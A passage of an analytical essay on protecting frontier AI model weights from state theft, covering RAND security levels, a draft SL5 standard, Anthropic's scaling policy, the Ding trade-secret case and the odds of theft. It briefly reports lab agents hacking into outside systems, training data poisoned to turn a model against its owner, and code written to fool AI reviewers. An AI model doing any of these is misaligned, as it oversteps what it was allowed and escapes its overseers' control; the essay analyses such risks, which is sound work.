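A cap that stretched the copying of a two-terabyte model over two years would be about 32 kilobytes, or roughly 5,000 English words, per second. That is ample for a few researchers reading results, but a thousand copies of the model, each writing 50 words a second, would produce ten times as much. A lab that used its model as a research workforce would have to keep most of that writing inside the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest discarding the model's intermediate reasoning and sending out only results or high-level plans. They have not settled on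 a number for the cap. Some of RAND's experts had considered the whole idea extremely useful, while others had considered it both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

The rules for the buildings come from those for US intelligence facilities. The buildings have no wireless devices and normally no windows, and people enter through pairs of interlocking doors. The walls block radio signals because computers give off faint emissions from which a state can extract information. Racks that hold the weights need their own shielding, which must weaken emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

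**Chips.** A lab can encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but a chip must decrypt them to use them. The draft requires accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, to do this in memory that the rest of the computer cannot read, to reject unsigned code and to resist physical tampering. Commercial chips do not yet do all of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on a separate processor, and manufacturers do not design for an attacker with physical access. A lab cannot add these features later, because the manufacturer has to build them into the chip.

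**Staff.** The draft sorts every job into one of five levels of sensitivity. People at the top level go through the most thorough vetting, including interviews with references, and the lab repeats the screening every 13 months. Only they can enter the secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Critical operations on the weights must be approved by two people, one of them from the top level.

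Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough, since a company can lawfully see only some of what a state can find out about a job applicant. They add that labs may need classified contracts or new laws to get the government's help. Their draft also lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, and they ask whether that gives any real assurance.

Long-distance links between a lab's sites are another uncertainty. The draft calls for at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic, but it leaves open whether even this would withstand a leading state. Large transfers between enclaves would have to be made on encrypted drives, which could rule out training one model across several distant data centres.

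Incoming data is the hardest problem to solve. An air-gapped lab still needs training data and software from outside, and an attacker could hide material in them that corrupts a model or turns it against its owner. The draft would have labs hold everything that comes in in a separate area until it passes automated screening, and have people review what the software flags. But it says the best available screening is "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries" and calls for research to improve it. Because RAND defines SL5 by the attackers it stops, a lab could follow the whole draft and still fall short of SL5.

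NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft from the US standards agency, contains no equally demanding requirements. It looks for gaps in the protection of AI data centres and makes basic recommendations.

### How likely is "secure"?

RAND's definition of SL5 does not include a probability. Thwarting "most" operations could mean stopping 51 in 100 or 99 in 100, and the difference matters a great deal to the race-to-lead argument.

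One participant in an online forum discussion defined "state-proof" security as having an 80–90% chance of protecting the weights for two years from a Chinese theft effort that ranked among the country's top three cyberattacks of the year. He thought SL5 roughly corresponded to this. Another participant, who had worked in formal security, replied that state-proof security "definitely isn't" a thing. He did not believe anyone could protect a file in constant use against such an effort for two years, and he thought RAND had left out some standard espionage techniques. He also doubted that labs would accept the isolation required. In his experience, organisations that refuse the measures they need adopt something weaker and call it equivalent.

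Neither of them had data, and it is hard to see how anyone could get much, because top-priority operations are rare and secret and a lab may not notice a theft. The 80–90% figure is best read as a target for labs, and it is still useful for working out how much protection meeting that target would give.

The chance of keeping the weights secure depends heavily on how long they need protection. If the risk is constant over time, a 90% chance of keeping them secure for two years is equivalent to a 95% chance for one year and 77% for five. A lab that needs to protect a model only through a short sprint has better odds than one that must protect it until a long programme of safety research is finished.

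RAND's experts scored single operations, but RAND warns that repeated attempts raise the chance of a theft. If a lab defeats 90% of standard state operations, and each attempt is independent of the others, it has a 59% chance of stopping five attempts in a row and a 35% chance of stopping ten. To have a 90% chance of stopping all ten, it would have to defeat about 99% of such operations.

### Several labs

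The United States has several frontier labs, and a rival may need only one of their models. Suppose four labs have equally good models, each has a probability *p* of keeping its weights for two years, and the risks are independent. The chance that at least one lab loses its weights is

1 − *p*⁴.

If each of the four companies has a 90% chance (*p*) of keeping its weights, the chance that at least one loses them is about 34%. If *p* is 80%, that chance is about 59%. So even when each company's security looks good, the country can still be more likely than not to lose a model. For a 90% chance that all four keep their weights, each would need a *p* of about 97%.

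This assumes that the rival makes a full effort against every lab. If it could mount only two such operations, the chance of at least one theft would be 19% at the higher level of security and 36% at the lower. But if it had years to do it, it could attack the labs one at a time until it succeeded, which would bring the chance back up to 34% and 59%, respectively.

The labs' risks are also unlikely to be independent. Labs buy from some of the same suppliers, and if they all adopt the same standard, any flaw in it will affect them all. The table keeps each lab's risk fixed and varies how much of it comes from a common flaw that would expose all four at once.

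| Source of each lab's risk | At least one theft, if each lab's risk is 10% | All four robbed, if each lab's risk is 10% | At least one theft, if each lab's risk is 20% | All four robbed, if each lab's risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely separate | 34% | 0.01% | 59% | 0.16% |
| Half from a common flaw | 23% | 5% | 44% | 10% |
| Entirely from a common flaw | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% |

Correlated risks make the rival less likely to get even one model, because thefts tend to hit all the labs together. If the four models are equally good, stealing the other three adds little to stealing the first, so by this measure correlated risks are better for the country's lead.

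I would not draw much comfort from this, and a lab should not either, because the table holds each lab's risk fixed.

In practice, a flaw the labs share usually adds to the risk. If someone judged each lab 90% safe on its own, and a weakness then turned up in a chip they all use, every lab would be less safe than estimated. States also keep attack tools that work on many targets, as RAND notes, so a method that succeeds against one lab may be easy to try on the next. Labs can offset some of this by warning each other quickly. If the forum sceptic is right that the SL5 measures do not work, they will fail at all four labs.

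One weak lab affects the chance of a theft more than correlation between the labs' risks does. If four labs each have an independent 90% chance of keeping their weights secure, the chance of at least one theft is 34%. If one of them has only a 50% chance, that rises to 64%. Improving the other three to 99% would reduce it only to 51%, while bringing the weak lab up to 90% would return it to 34%. A rival that can tell which lab is weakest will start there, so the security of the others will hardly matter.

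A lab that keeps its weights in several places has the same problem. The blogger elsiejang1 points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that handles them. OpenAI, for example, announced deals in 2025 to add chips from Broadcom and AMD to its Nvidia ones, and each type has its own security design.

How much a poorly secured lab could shorten the country's lead depends on how good its model is. In the worked example of theft, the rival stole from the leader and ended up three months behind. If it had stolen from a lab three months behind the leader, it would have ended up six months behind. To preserve a 12-month lead under those assumptions, the United States would have to secure every lab less than nine months behind its best one.

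## How well are frontier labs protected now?

Specialists mostly estimate the labs' security at between SL2 and SL3. Security at that level would stop most opportunistic criminals and perhaps a well-funded gang, but not a leading state. These estimates are informed guesses, because no lab is known to publish an independently audited security level.

### The outside estimates

Jeffrey Ladish worked on security at Anthropic until 2022 and went on to run Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In his February talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) offered an "informed guess" that most labs were between SL2 and SL3, and added that companies might differ quite a bit. He thought they were fairly safe from opportunists, less safe from well-funded criminals, and not at all safe from a leading state that made them a priority.

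Lisa Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, gave a slightly higher estimate 15 months later in *Security*, a conference talk. She said that most labs were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3. A few of the most advanced might have begun on SL4, while some were still much lower. She had no official figures because labs did not state their levels publicly.

Some labs may have fallen short of even SL2. She said in her talk that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own machines, including laptops, though she expected this to become rarer. RAND's measures for SL2 include keeping weights only on servers, so a lab that allowed copies on researchers' machines had not fully met SL2, however good the rest of its security was.

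Both speakers know the labs well, but both campaign for better security, which may lead them to give low estimates. The estimates are also old. Thiergart's was 18 months old by November 2026, and a lab's security can change a lot in that time. According to Ladish, for example, Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time people in 2022 to a few dozen by early 2024.

The labs' security would have to be far better than these estimates suggest to keep out a leading state. On RAND's scale, a top-priority state operation can have 100 times as many people and 1,000 times as much money as the attackers that an SL3 lab should withstand. Ladish thinks the most advanced states can break into almost any target, but choose their targets carefully because the operations are expensive. If so, how many models China steals depends more on how much it wants them than on the labs' defenses.

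### What Anthropic promises

Some labs publish policies under which models with more dangerous capabilities get stronger protection. Anthropic has had one, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since 2023. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI set their own rules and are not bound by Anthropic's.

Until February 2026, Anthropic presented the policy as a condition on its own work. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. It grouped these measures into AI Safety Levels, which differ from RAND's security levels. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how Anthropic adopted the third level, ASL-3, in May 2025 for the release of Claude Opus 4.

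*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, ETO AGORA's summary of an earlier version of the policy, describes the ASL-3 security standard as protection against theft by non-state attackers, so it was never meant to stop a leading state. Anthropic narrowed the standard further in the month it took effect. The standard already didn't cover highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and version 2.2 extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised, according to the policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic called this a minor revision. But RAND's SL3 is meant to stop disloyal insiders, so a lab could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

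Within those limits, the measures are substantial. In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of planned controls, many of them already in place. Staff would need another person's approval to access the weights, and their access would be temporary. The company would also plant fake weights to expose intruders, sweep its offices for listening devices and hire outside specialists to attack its systems.

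Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the February 2026 rewrite, changed the company's commitments by separating what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not commit to the industry measures if others ignore them. The table summarizes the parts about theft from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

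| What a model can do | What Anthropic plans to do on its own | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses | Security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
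| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Carry out "moonshot" security research, and log and analyse all critical AI development | Security roughly at SL4, and protection even against insiders with full access |

The last row matters most to the race-to-lead argument, because an automated AI researcher is the model Aschenbrenner most fears China will steal. Anthropic will consider this threshold met if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

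By that point, Anthropic plans to have completed significant research projects on how to stop the world's best-resourced attackers. It had launched these projects by April 2026. But the projects could fail, and Anthropic's policy does not commit it to being able to stop such attackers by the time it has the model. Anthropic could therefore automate AI research and carry out its security plan without reaching SL4.

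Models may be close to the threshold. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an easier threshold, for automating entry-level AI research, but added that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule this out with confidence.

Even the industry recommendation looks low by RAND's definitions. Anthropic wants labs to make a strong argument that theft will not help anyone cause a catastrophe, including people backed by top-tier states, and expects this to require roughly SL4. But SL4 protects only against a leading state's standard operations, and stealing an automated AI researcher would surely be a top priority for such a state. Anthropic does say labs should match their security to the strongest plausible attacker, which could justify a higher level.

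It makes an exception for attackers bound by a credible, industry-wide safety regime, whom labs would not need to treat as threats to their weights. An agreement that included China could therefore lower the level of security American labs need, if they could trust China to comply.

Anthropic gives two reasons for no longer making the stronger measures a condition. In its announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it writes that one company would probably find it "difficult or impossible" to achieve some protections it had envisaged for later models, such as those against misuse by states. It had hoped governments would be helping by then. It also argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace.

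This second argument partly applies to theft. If a careful lab paused while a less secure lab at the same level continued, China could steal from the less secure lab, and the pause would do little to protect the American lead. But if the careful lab is ahead of the others, a pause keeps a better model out of China's reach. And if every lab waits for the others to pause first, none of them will. Anthropic has partly addressed this by making some commitments that apply only when it is confident that the other relevant developers are also following the recommendations.

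The rewrite did introduce more outside scrutiny. Once a model crosses the research threshold, Anthropic plans to have at least one independent expert party review its published risk reports. A trust that helps oversee the company can approve the choice of reviewer. This is a real check, but reviewing a company's account of its risks does not certify that it has reached a RAND security level. Anthropic can also redact sensitive details from what it publishes.

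### The engineer who copied Google's files

The best-documented theft from a frontier lab shows how a trusted employee can get past ordinary security. Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that he copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023.

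The files he took concerned Google's AI chips, the software that lets thousands of them work together, and a network component that moves data between them. As far as the charges show, he did not take any model weights. The files were closer to algorithmic insights than to a finished model, and they would have helped a rival build the infrastructure for training large models.

Google had many of the defences a security specialist would ask for. According to the indictment, it monitored data leaving its network, required two-factor login, restricted sensitive files to staff who needed them and checked whether an employee's login matched the building where his badge had been used. But Ding needed many of the files for his job, and he copied them in a way that avoided immediate detection. While he was in China in December 2023, a colleague scanned his badge in the United States so he appeared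 to be at work.

Google noticed a new upload that month and questioned him. On 8 December he signed a statement saying he had deleted everything, but did not mention the earlier files. He then downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer, according to trial evidence summarised in the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Google did not discover the earlier copying until about 29 December, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up.

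That was 19 months after the first upload and nearly eight months after the last of the main series. Google had been recording employees' file transfers throughout, and found the old uploads when it searched Ding's history. If he had been more discreet about his start-up, Google might have taken longer to look.

A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Department of Justice called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts but let the trade-secret convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government.

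Each of those seven counts carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay about $189,000 in restitution. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports an additional fine of $25,000, while Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports $2,500. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, but the judge said the offence was too serious for a sentence without prison and called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property".

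In October, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with the thefts, according to Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction.

Google's weights may have been harder to take than the documents Ding stole. Documents are small, and many employees need to read them, whereas a lab can keep weights on a few servers and watch for very large transfers. The thefts also began in 2022, before the recent growth in security teams. But Ding was the kind of attacker that SL3 is meant to stop, and Thiergart, who cites the case, notes that most people regard Google as one of the leaders in security. A lab that cannot stop its own staff from stealing such files will struggle to protect its algorithmic insights from a state.

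### The Khanna letters

In letters dated 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, questioned the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) about the theft of model weights. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to the companies' weights, and for information on their defences. Alper reports this in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of a Reuters story.

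Khanna's warning closely follows Aschenbrenner's. Khanna wrote that China could erase the American lead in AI with a single click by stealing an advanced model, and that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger humanity. He added that no country's security and economic prospects had ever depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a few companies. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

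Full answers would be useful, though they could cover only attempts the companies had noticed. They might also show which labs have the weakest defences.

The companies have had trouble containing their own models as well as keeping intruders out. Alper reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents hacked into outside systems and that Meta and Google saw similar behaviour, so a lab cannot assume that its barriers will contain a capable model.

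### Few thefts, or few discovered?

Publicly known thefts of model weights are rare. Alper contrasts them with the many cases in which OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies of distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. Either there have been few thefts, or capable states have stolen weights without getting caught.

There are good reasons to think thefts have been few. Frontier models have so far gone out of date within months, and Chinese companies already make models that are nearly as good. They can also copy many capabilities without breaking into a lab. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. A state also may not want to use its best methods of attack on a chatbot that will soon be obsolete, because it can lose those methods once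 a defender discovers them.

The gap between American and Chinese models also shows no clear sign of a theft. If a Chinese company had obtained the best American weights and released a model built on them, the gap should have narrowed sharply. According to Epoch AI, it has not fallen below four months since 2023, whereas the thief in the worked example ended up three months behind.

But that evidence covers only models that the public can test. An intelligence agency could keep a stolen model for its own use, perhaps for hacking or studying how American systems behave. It might not share the model even with Chinese companies, because a public product could reveal the theft.

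The argument that some thefts have gone undiscovered rests mostly on how states have treated other targets. Ladish points to leaked lists of targets from the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service. Most of those targets never appeared in public reports of attacks, which fits what RAND's experts said about top state operations. Labs may also keep quiet about thefts they discover, since admitting them could drive customers away.

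In the Ding case, a careless thief went unnoticed for more than a year and a half at a company known for its security, so a professional might well do better. Even with his files and business plans, the court found too little evidence to tie him to the Chinese government. A theft may therefore become public without anyone being able to prove that a state was behind it.

Still, some very large state thefts come to light. Ladish describes how China stole plans for the F-35 fighter by breaking into less secure contractors and working its way to others, and how it took 22 million personnel records from the US government. If China had stolen weights many times, at least one case would probably have surfaced by now.

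A lack of public reports is stronger evidence that no thefts happened if thefts are likely to become public. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that states have stolen frontier weights three times and a 50% chance that they have never done so. For simplicity, suppose also that no case has become public. If each theft had a 50% chance of becoming public, the chance that all three stayed secret would be 12.5%, and the person should now be about 89% confident that there were no thefts. If each theft had only a 10% chance of becoming public, all three would stay secret 73% of the time, and the person's confidence should rise only to 58%.

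RAND's experts' comments on secrecy make the lower figure more plausible for top state operations. If that figure is right, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that thefts have been few. The state of China's public models is better evidence, but only against thefts that Chinese companies have put to use.

Even if no weights have been stolen, that doesn't show the labs could stop a theft. China might already be able to steal the weights and be waiting for a more valuable model, as it does in *AI 2027*. In that case, no thefts would occur until the labs were close to automating AI research.

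## Can labs reach the highest security level in time, and at what cost?

If China is waiting for a model that can automate AI research, American labs have until that model exists to prepare for a top-priority attempt to steal it. Most specialists who have published a view expect that the labs won't be ready by then.

### How long SL5 would take

RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024. Its list of SL5 measures included only things engineers could plausibly build without novel research. But some of these products did not exist yet, such as a tamper-resistant device that would hold a model's weights and let people run the model without being able to read the weights.

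Sella Nevo, RAND's lead author, proposed a way to reach SL5 in a 2025 essay for the Institute for Progress. He wrote that even if American security depended on it tomorrow, the country would be "years away" from being able to protect its AI systems against hostile states. He wanted the White House to coordinate a two-to-three-year sprint covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. It would start with small prototype sites and end with full-scale SL5 data centres, which the government would own and run in partnership with companies. The data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars.

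Harris and Harris (2025), who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, reached a similar view in *America's Superintelligence Project* after interviewing more than 100 people, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and data-centre builders. They wrote that the United States might have to start building a secure, gigawatt-scale data centre within months. They also repeated an allegation from lab insiders that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. The insiders are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check their claim.

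In the same month, AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) concluded that a secure "Manhattan Project" for AI would need decades' worth of counter-espionage techniques, plus defences that nobody had invented.

| Source | Date | How far off is SL5? | What takes the time? | What would the government do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 2024 | Not possible at the time | Products that still need development | Probably help with some measures |
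| Situational Awareness | June 2024 | Probably many years of lead time | New hardware, new cluster designs, repeated testing | Run the project, more or less |
| Harris and Harris | April 2025 | Years for essential infrastructure | Chips, supply chains, a new data centre | Work with industry on an unprecedented scale |
| AI Frontiers | April 2025 | No date | Vetting, secure buildings, uninvented defences | Lead the project, if there is one |
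| Institute for Progress | 2025 | "Years away", with a sprint of 2–3 years | Research, prototypes, then construction | Lead the sprint and own the full-scale sites |
| Thiergart and colleagues | March 2026 | An option by 2028/2029, active within six months of a decision | Buildings, chips, staff vetting | Possibly help to vet staff |

These judgements are less independent than they appear in the table. Nevo led the RAND study and is the main expert in the AI Frontiers article, Aschenbrenner calls RAND's report the best public resource, and the SL5 Task Force uses RAND's definitions. Everyone in the table also wants more effort on security. Harris and Harris did the most independent research, and they agree that reaching the highest security level will take years.

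The Task Force's date is a goal, and meeting it depends partly on research. The group says that screening incoming data reliably will require a breakthrough, which labs cannot schedule.

### A gap of one or two years

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's plans as a reason for urgency and quote Anthropic's chief executive as saying that AI may be only one or two years from building its own next generation. Both companies have an interest in appearing close to the goal, and both could be late. If automated research arrived in 2030 or later, the Task Force's schedule would be fast enough.

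If OpenAI is on time, the schedule for SL5 is probably too slow. Even if the SL5 option became available at the very start of 2028 and the labs began the six-month switch at once, they would finish about three months after OpenAI's date. If the option arrived at the end of 2028, SL5 would be in place 15 months after that date, and if it arrived at the end of 2029, 27 months after. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), which hosts the Task Force, thinks SL5 will probably come after automated AI research unless something changes. Nevo's sprint would also end after OpenAI's date if it began now, in late 2028 or 2029. Had it begun when he proposed it, it would have ended in 2027 or 2028.

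A gap of a year or two would be long enough for several thefts. If a lab below SL5 had a 50% chance each year of keeping its weights from a top-priority operation, it would have only a 25% chance of keeping them through a two-year gap. As in the worked example, a rival that put a newly stolen model to use every six months would never be more than nine months behind.

The gap would also come at the worst time. If automated researchers sped up work on algorithms tenfold, as they do at one stage of *AI 2027*, most of the period in which labs needed SL5 might be over before it was ready.

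Security below SL5 would still matter during the gap. Aschenbrenner points out that American labs only have to stay ahead of the effort China is actually making, and he doubted in 2024 that China was trying its hardest. SL4 would force China to use its best people and methods. It would also keep out weaker states and criminals, so even if China stole a model, fewer others would.

### Why money buys little time

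Tens of billions of dollars is about the price of one of the large clusters that Aschenbrenner expects, so the companies and the government could raise the money. But much of the work has to happen in a fixed order.

Chips are the clearest case of security work that has to start early. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a lab has to persuade the manufacturer before the chip's basic design is settled, and that a security feature then takes years to develop. A lab that asked in 2027 for a feature it needed in 2028 would very likely be too late. A lab can avoid one of the problems without the manufacturer's help by letting the chips run only a small set of programs that it has checked for leaks, individually and in combination. This makes the lab's own engineering more complicated.

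Securing the chip supply chain would take even longer. Harris and Harris report that American data centres depend on Chinese-made components, many of which an adversary could use for spying or sabotage, and that Taiwan manufactures and packages most AI chips. Moving this production to the United States would take years. They think a project could go ahead with existing parts if it accepted some hard trade-offs.

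Construction also takes time because builders have to learn from the early facilities what works. According to Nevo, no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a determined state. He therefore wants a feasibility study first, then small sites that run finished models, and only then full-scale centres. In an emergency, the small sites could hold a model that turned out after training to be too dangerous to keep elsewhere. But they are poorly suited to research, so an automated AI researcher kept there would be secure but unable to do much of its work.

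According to AI Frontiers, a standard government background check can take months or years. By some counts, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers are originally from China, and investigators might be unable to complete the checks for a large share of the people a project would want. Hiring more investigators would shorten the wait but would not give them access to Chinese government records. Excluding these researchers would slow the work, and some might return to China and work for labs there.

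How much this matters depends on how many people need clearance. Aschenbrenner proposes that all research staff work in government-grade secure rooms. Nevo told AI Frontiers that this is "very, very far" from what SL5 requires, because most lab work does not involve reading the full weights of the best model. By his account, only small groups would work under the strictest rules.

Labs also have to protect every place where the model runs, so Aschenbrenner wants inference clusters, which run finished models, to be as secure as training clusters. This is harder when the model serves customers. Nevo says there is currently no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its weights. In cryptography, he says, decades of attacks have shown that people can use a secret key a hundred million times without revealing it. Nobody has that much experience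 with language models, and labs can't gain it quickly by spending more money.

Staff need time to adapt too. A safety researcher argued in an online forum that a lab that announced a finished SL5 system would get many requests for exceptions from people who could no longer do their jobs. He also doubted that labs could simply replace risky outside software with their own. Software that few people have used tends to contain more undiscovered flaws than a popular package, so an attacker might find the replacement easier to break.

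### Why no lab wants to go first

When a lab tightens its security, it alone slows down, while the whole country shares the benefit. Nevo calls this an externality. If a foreign state planted a hidden weakness in a model for use in a future war, it would not affect the developer's peacetime profits. He adds that the labs compete so closely that any lab that invested heavily in security on its own would risk falling behind. In 2025, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI named no concrete security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism more likely.

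One former OpenAI researcher gave Harris and Harris a more cynical explanation. He guessed that the company's leaders knew China could break in, but expected at most "a slap on the wrist" from the government for bad security, while falling behind in the race would mean losing their power and their chance at glory. He admitted he had no direct knowledge of their thinking, and Harris and Harris say others did not share his view. Many executives, in their opinion, simply underestimate foreign spies.

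Even a lab that cared only about the national interest would have reason to hesitate before tightening its security alone. Suppose four equally good labs each have a 50% chance of keeping their weights from being stolen for two years, with independent risks. The chance that at least one lab's weights are stolen is about 94%. If one lab raises its chance of keeping its weights to 99% and the others do nothing, the chance of at least one theft falls only to 88%. If all four do it, the chance falls to 4%. The first lab's sacrifice therefore achieves little unless the others follow or its model is well ahead of theirs.

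Aschenbrenner describes the same problem as a tragedy of the commons. A 10% slowdown could hurt a lab that accepted it alone, but if every lab accepted it, none would fall behind another, which is an argument for a common rule. Labs also have a commercial reason to move early, because a government looking for a partner in a secret project would probably prefer a lab that already knew how to work under tight security.

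### The price in speed

Aschenbrenner suggests, as an illustration, that security might slow research by a tenth, but the true figure could be much higher. The experts RAND consulted gave very different estimates of how much the SL4 and SL5 measures would harm productivity, collaboration and company culture.

The researcher who predicted the flood of exceptions expects research to slow a lot. His colleagues would wait for approval to run experiments and use tools. They could not take large results out of the secure area, could discuss ideas with fewer people, and might not be allowed to use the newest model to help with their own work. He thinks these restrictions could hinder safety research more than other work, because much safety research consists of probing the most capable model available in many different ways. He still thinks labs should accept the slowdown.

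Whether American labs should adopt strict security, from the standpoint of a race, depends on the size of their lead over Chinese labs. Aschenbrenner assumed in 2024 that America was far ahead. A more recent estimate from 80,000 Hours puts the lead at six and a half months, and Chinese labs have roughly kept pace with American ones since 2023. The table shows the lead after two years of strict security with no theft, measured in months of progress at the American labs' normal pace. Under the assumptions of the worked example, labs that instead worked at full speed and had a model stolen at the end of the two years would be three months ahead.

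| Slowdown from security | 6.5-month lead, rival at full American pace | 6.5-month lead, rival at three-quarters of that pace | 12-month lead, rival at full American pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.1 | 10.1 | 9.6 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| 30% | −0.7 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| 50% | −5.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

With a 12-month lead, Aschenbrenner is right by a wide margin, and even a 30% slowdown is better than a theft. With a lead of six and a half months against an equally fast rival, the break-even point is a slowdown of about 15%. A 30% slowdown from security would put the United States slightly behind even without a theft.

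Tight security also keeps research methods from leaking, so Chinese labs would slow down too if they have been relying on American methods. The middle column shows this case, in which Aschenbrenner's argument could still hold. A rival that dropped to three-quarters of the American pace would lose more ground than the leader lost from a 20% slowdown. Aschenbrenner expects an effect of this kind because he thinks the leaks are constant and valuable. But even with a 10% slowdown, the best result in the table is about ten months, less than the year or two he wants for safety work.

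The comparison also assumes that theft is certain without strict security and impossible with it. If strict security instead reduced the chance of theft from 80% to 20%, and a theft again left a lead of three months, the average lead in the first column would be almost the same under both policies, at 3.9 months with strict security and a 10% slowdown and 3.7 months without them.

A lab can lose less progress by preparing early and tightening late. Nevo and the Task Force both want labs to have SL5 ready without necessarily using it, and Nevo argues that developing the tools does not in itself slow AI progress. A 20% slowdown would set a lab back 1.2 months if it lasted six months, and 4.8 months if it lasted two years. Aschenbrenner expects the government to demand extreme security eventually, and thinks a lab that has tightened its rules step by step will lose less time than one that has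 to change everything in a crisis. This approach requires someone to switch the measures on before a theft, accepting a certain slowdown while people still disagree about the danger.

Automation could also reduce the burden of security. Thiergart and colleagues' draft lets a model run its experiments outside the weight enclaves with code that no person has fully reviewed. A lab that relied mostly on AI researchers would have fewer people to vet and fewer waiting for permission.

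### Does AI help the thief or the guard?

Most of the public evidence from 2026 concerns attackers. In September, Anthropic published a 154-page report on misuse of its Claude models. *Anthropic's 154-Page Warning Is the Best Argument Yet for Beating China*, from the openly partisan newsletter Amuse on X, recounts a case in which Chinese operators, two of them undergraduates, ran an espionage campaign against roughly 50 organisations. They used AI agents that worked in parallel and searched for software flaws autonomously, and they broke into some of the targets and stole data. The labs' own agents have also hacked into outside systems this year.

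If AI can do the work of some human specialists, a small group can run operations that once needed a large one, and a lab built to SL3 may face attacks that RAND would have put at SL4. The students' campaign suggests that this is happening towards the lower end of the scale. It is weaker evidence about China's best intelligence units, which already have plenty of experts. For them, AI may mainly make it easier to attempt attacks more often.

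AI could also help recruit insiders. According to Amuse on X, another operation in Anthropic's report used Claude to look for leverage over Uyghurs in Syria whom the operators hoped to recruit, such as money trouble or relatives in Xinjiang. An intelligence service could search for vulnerable lab employees in much the same way.

Nevo warned in 2025 that attackers can use a new tool immediately, while defenders often have to test it, get approval and install it across important systems. Still, he cites figures showing that the share of companies using AI-powered systems to manage their security rose from 17% in May 2023 to 55% in August 2024. These figures count purchases and don't measure how many attacks the systems stopped.

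A frontier lab is better placed than most defenders because it can read its own source code and use its newest model to search for flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. This head start ends when the lab releases the model, because attackers can then use it too, as the Chinese operators in Anthropic's report used Claude. Keeping its best model private for longer would give a lab more time to fix flaws. AI might eventually do more than find individual flaws. Nevo wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop ways of rewriting insecure software and proving mathematically that it behaves as intended, because a leading lab's code can have billions of lines.

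None of this protects buildings or vets employees. Relying on AI for defence also gives attackers a new target, because they can write code designed to fool the model that reviews it. The evidence so far favours attackers, but it is skewed because successful attacks tend to become public eventually, while flaws that labs quietly fix do not.

### What the government has done and could compel

A US executive order of 2 June 2026 asks AI developers to voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before giving other partners access. It also tells national-security agencies to set up a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity, as described in McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

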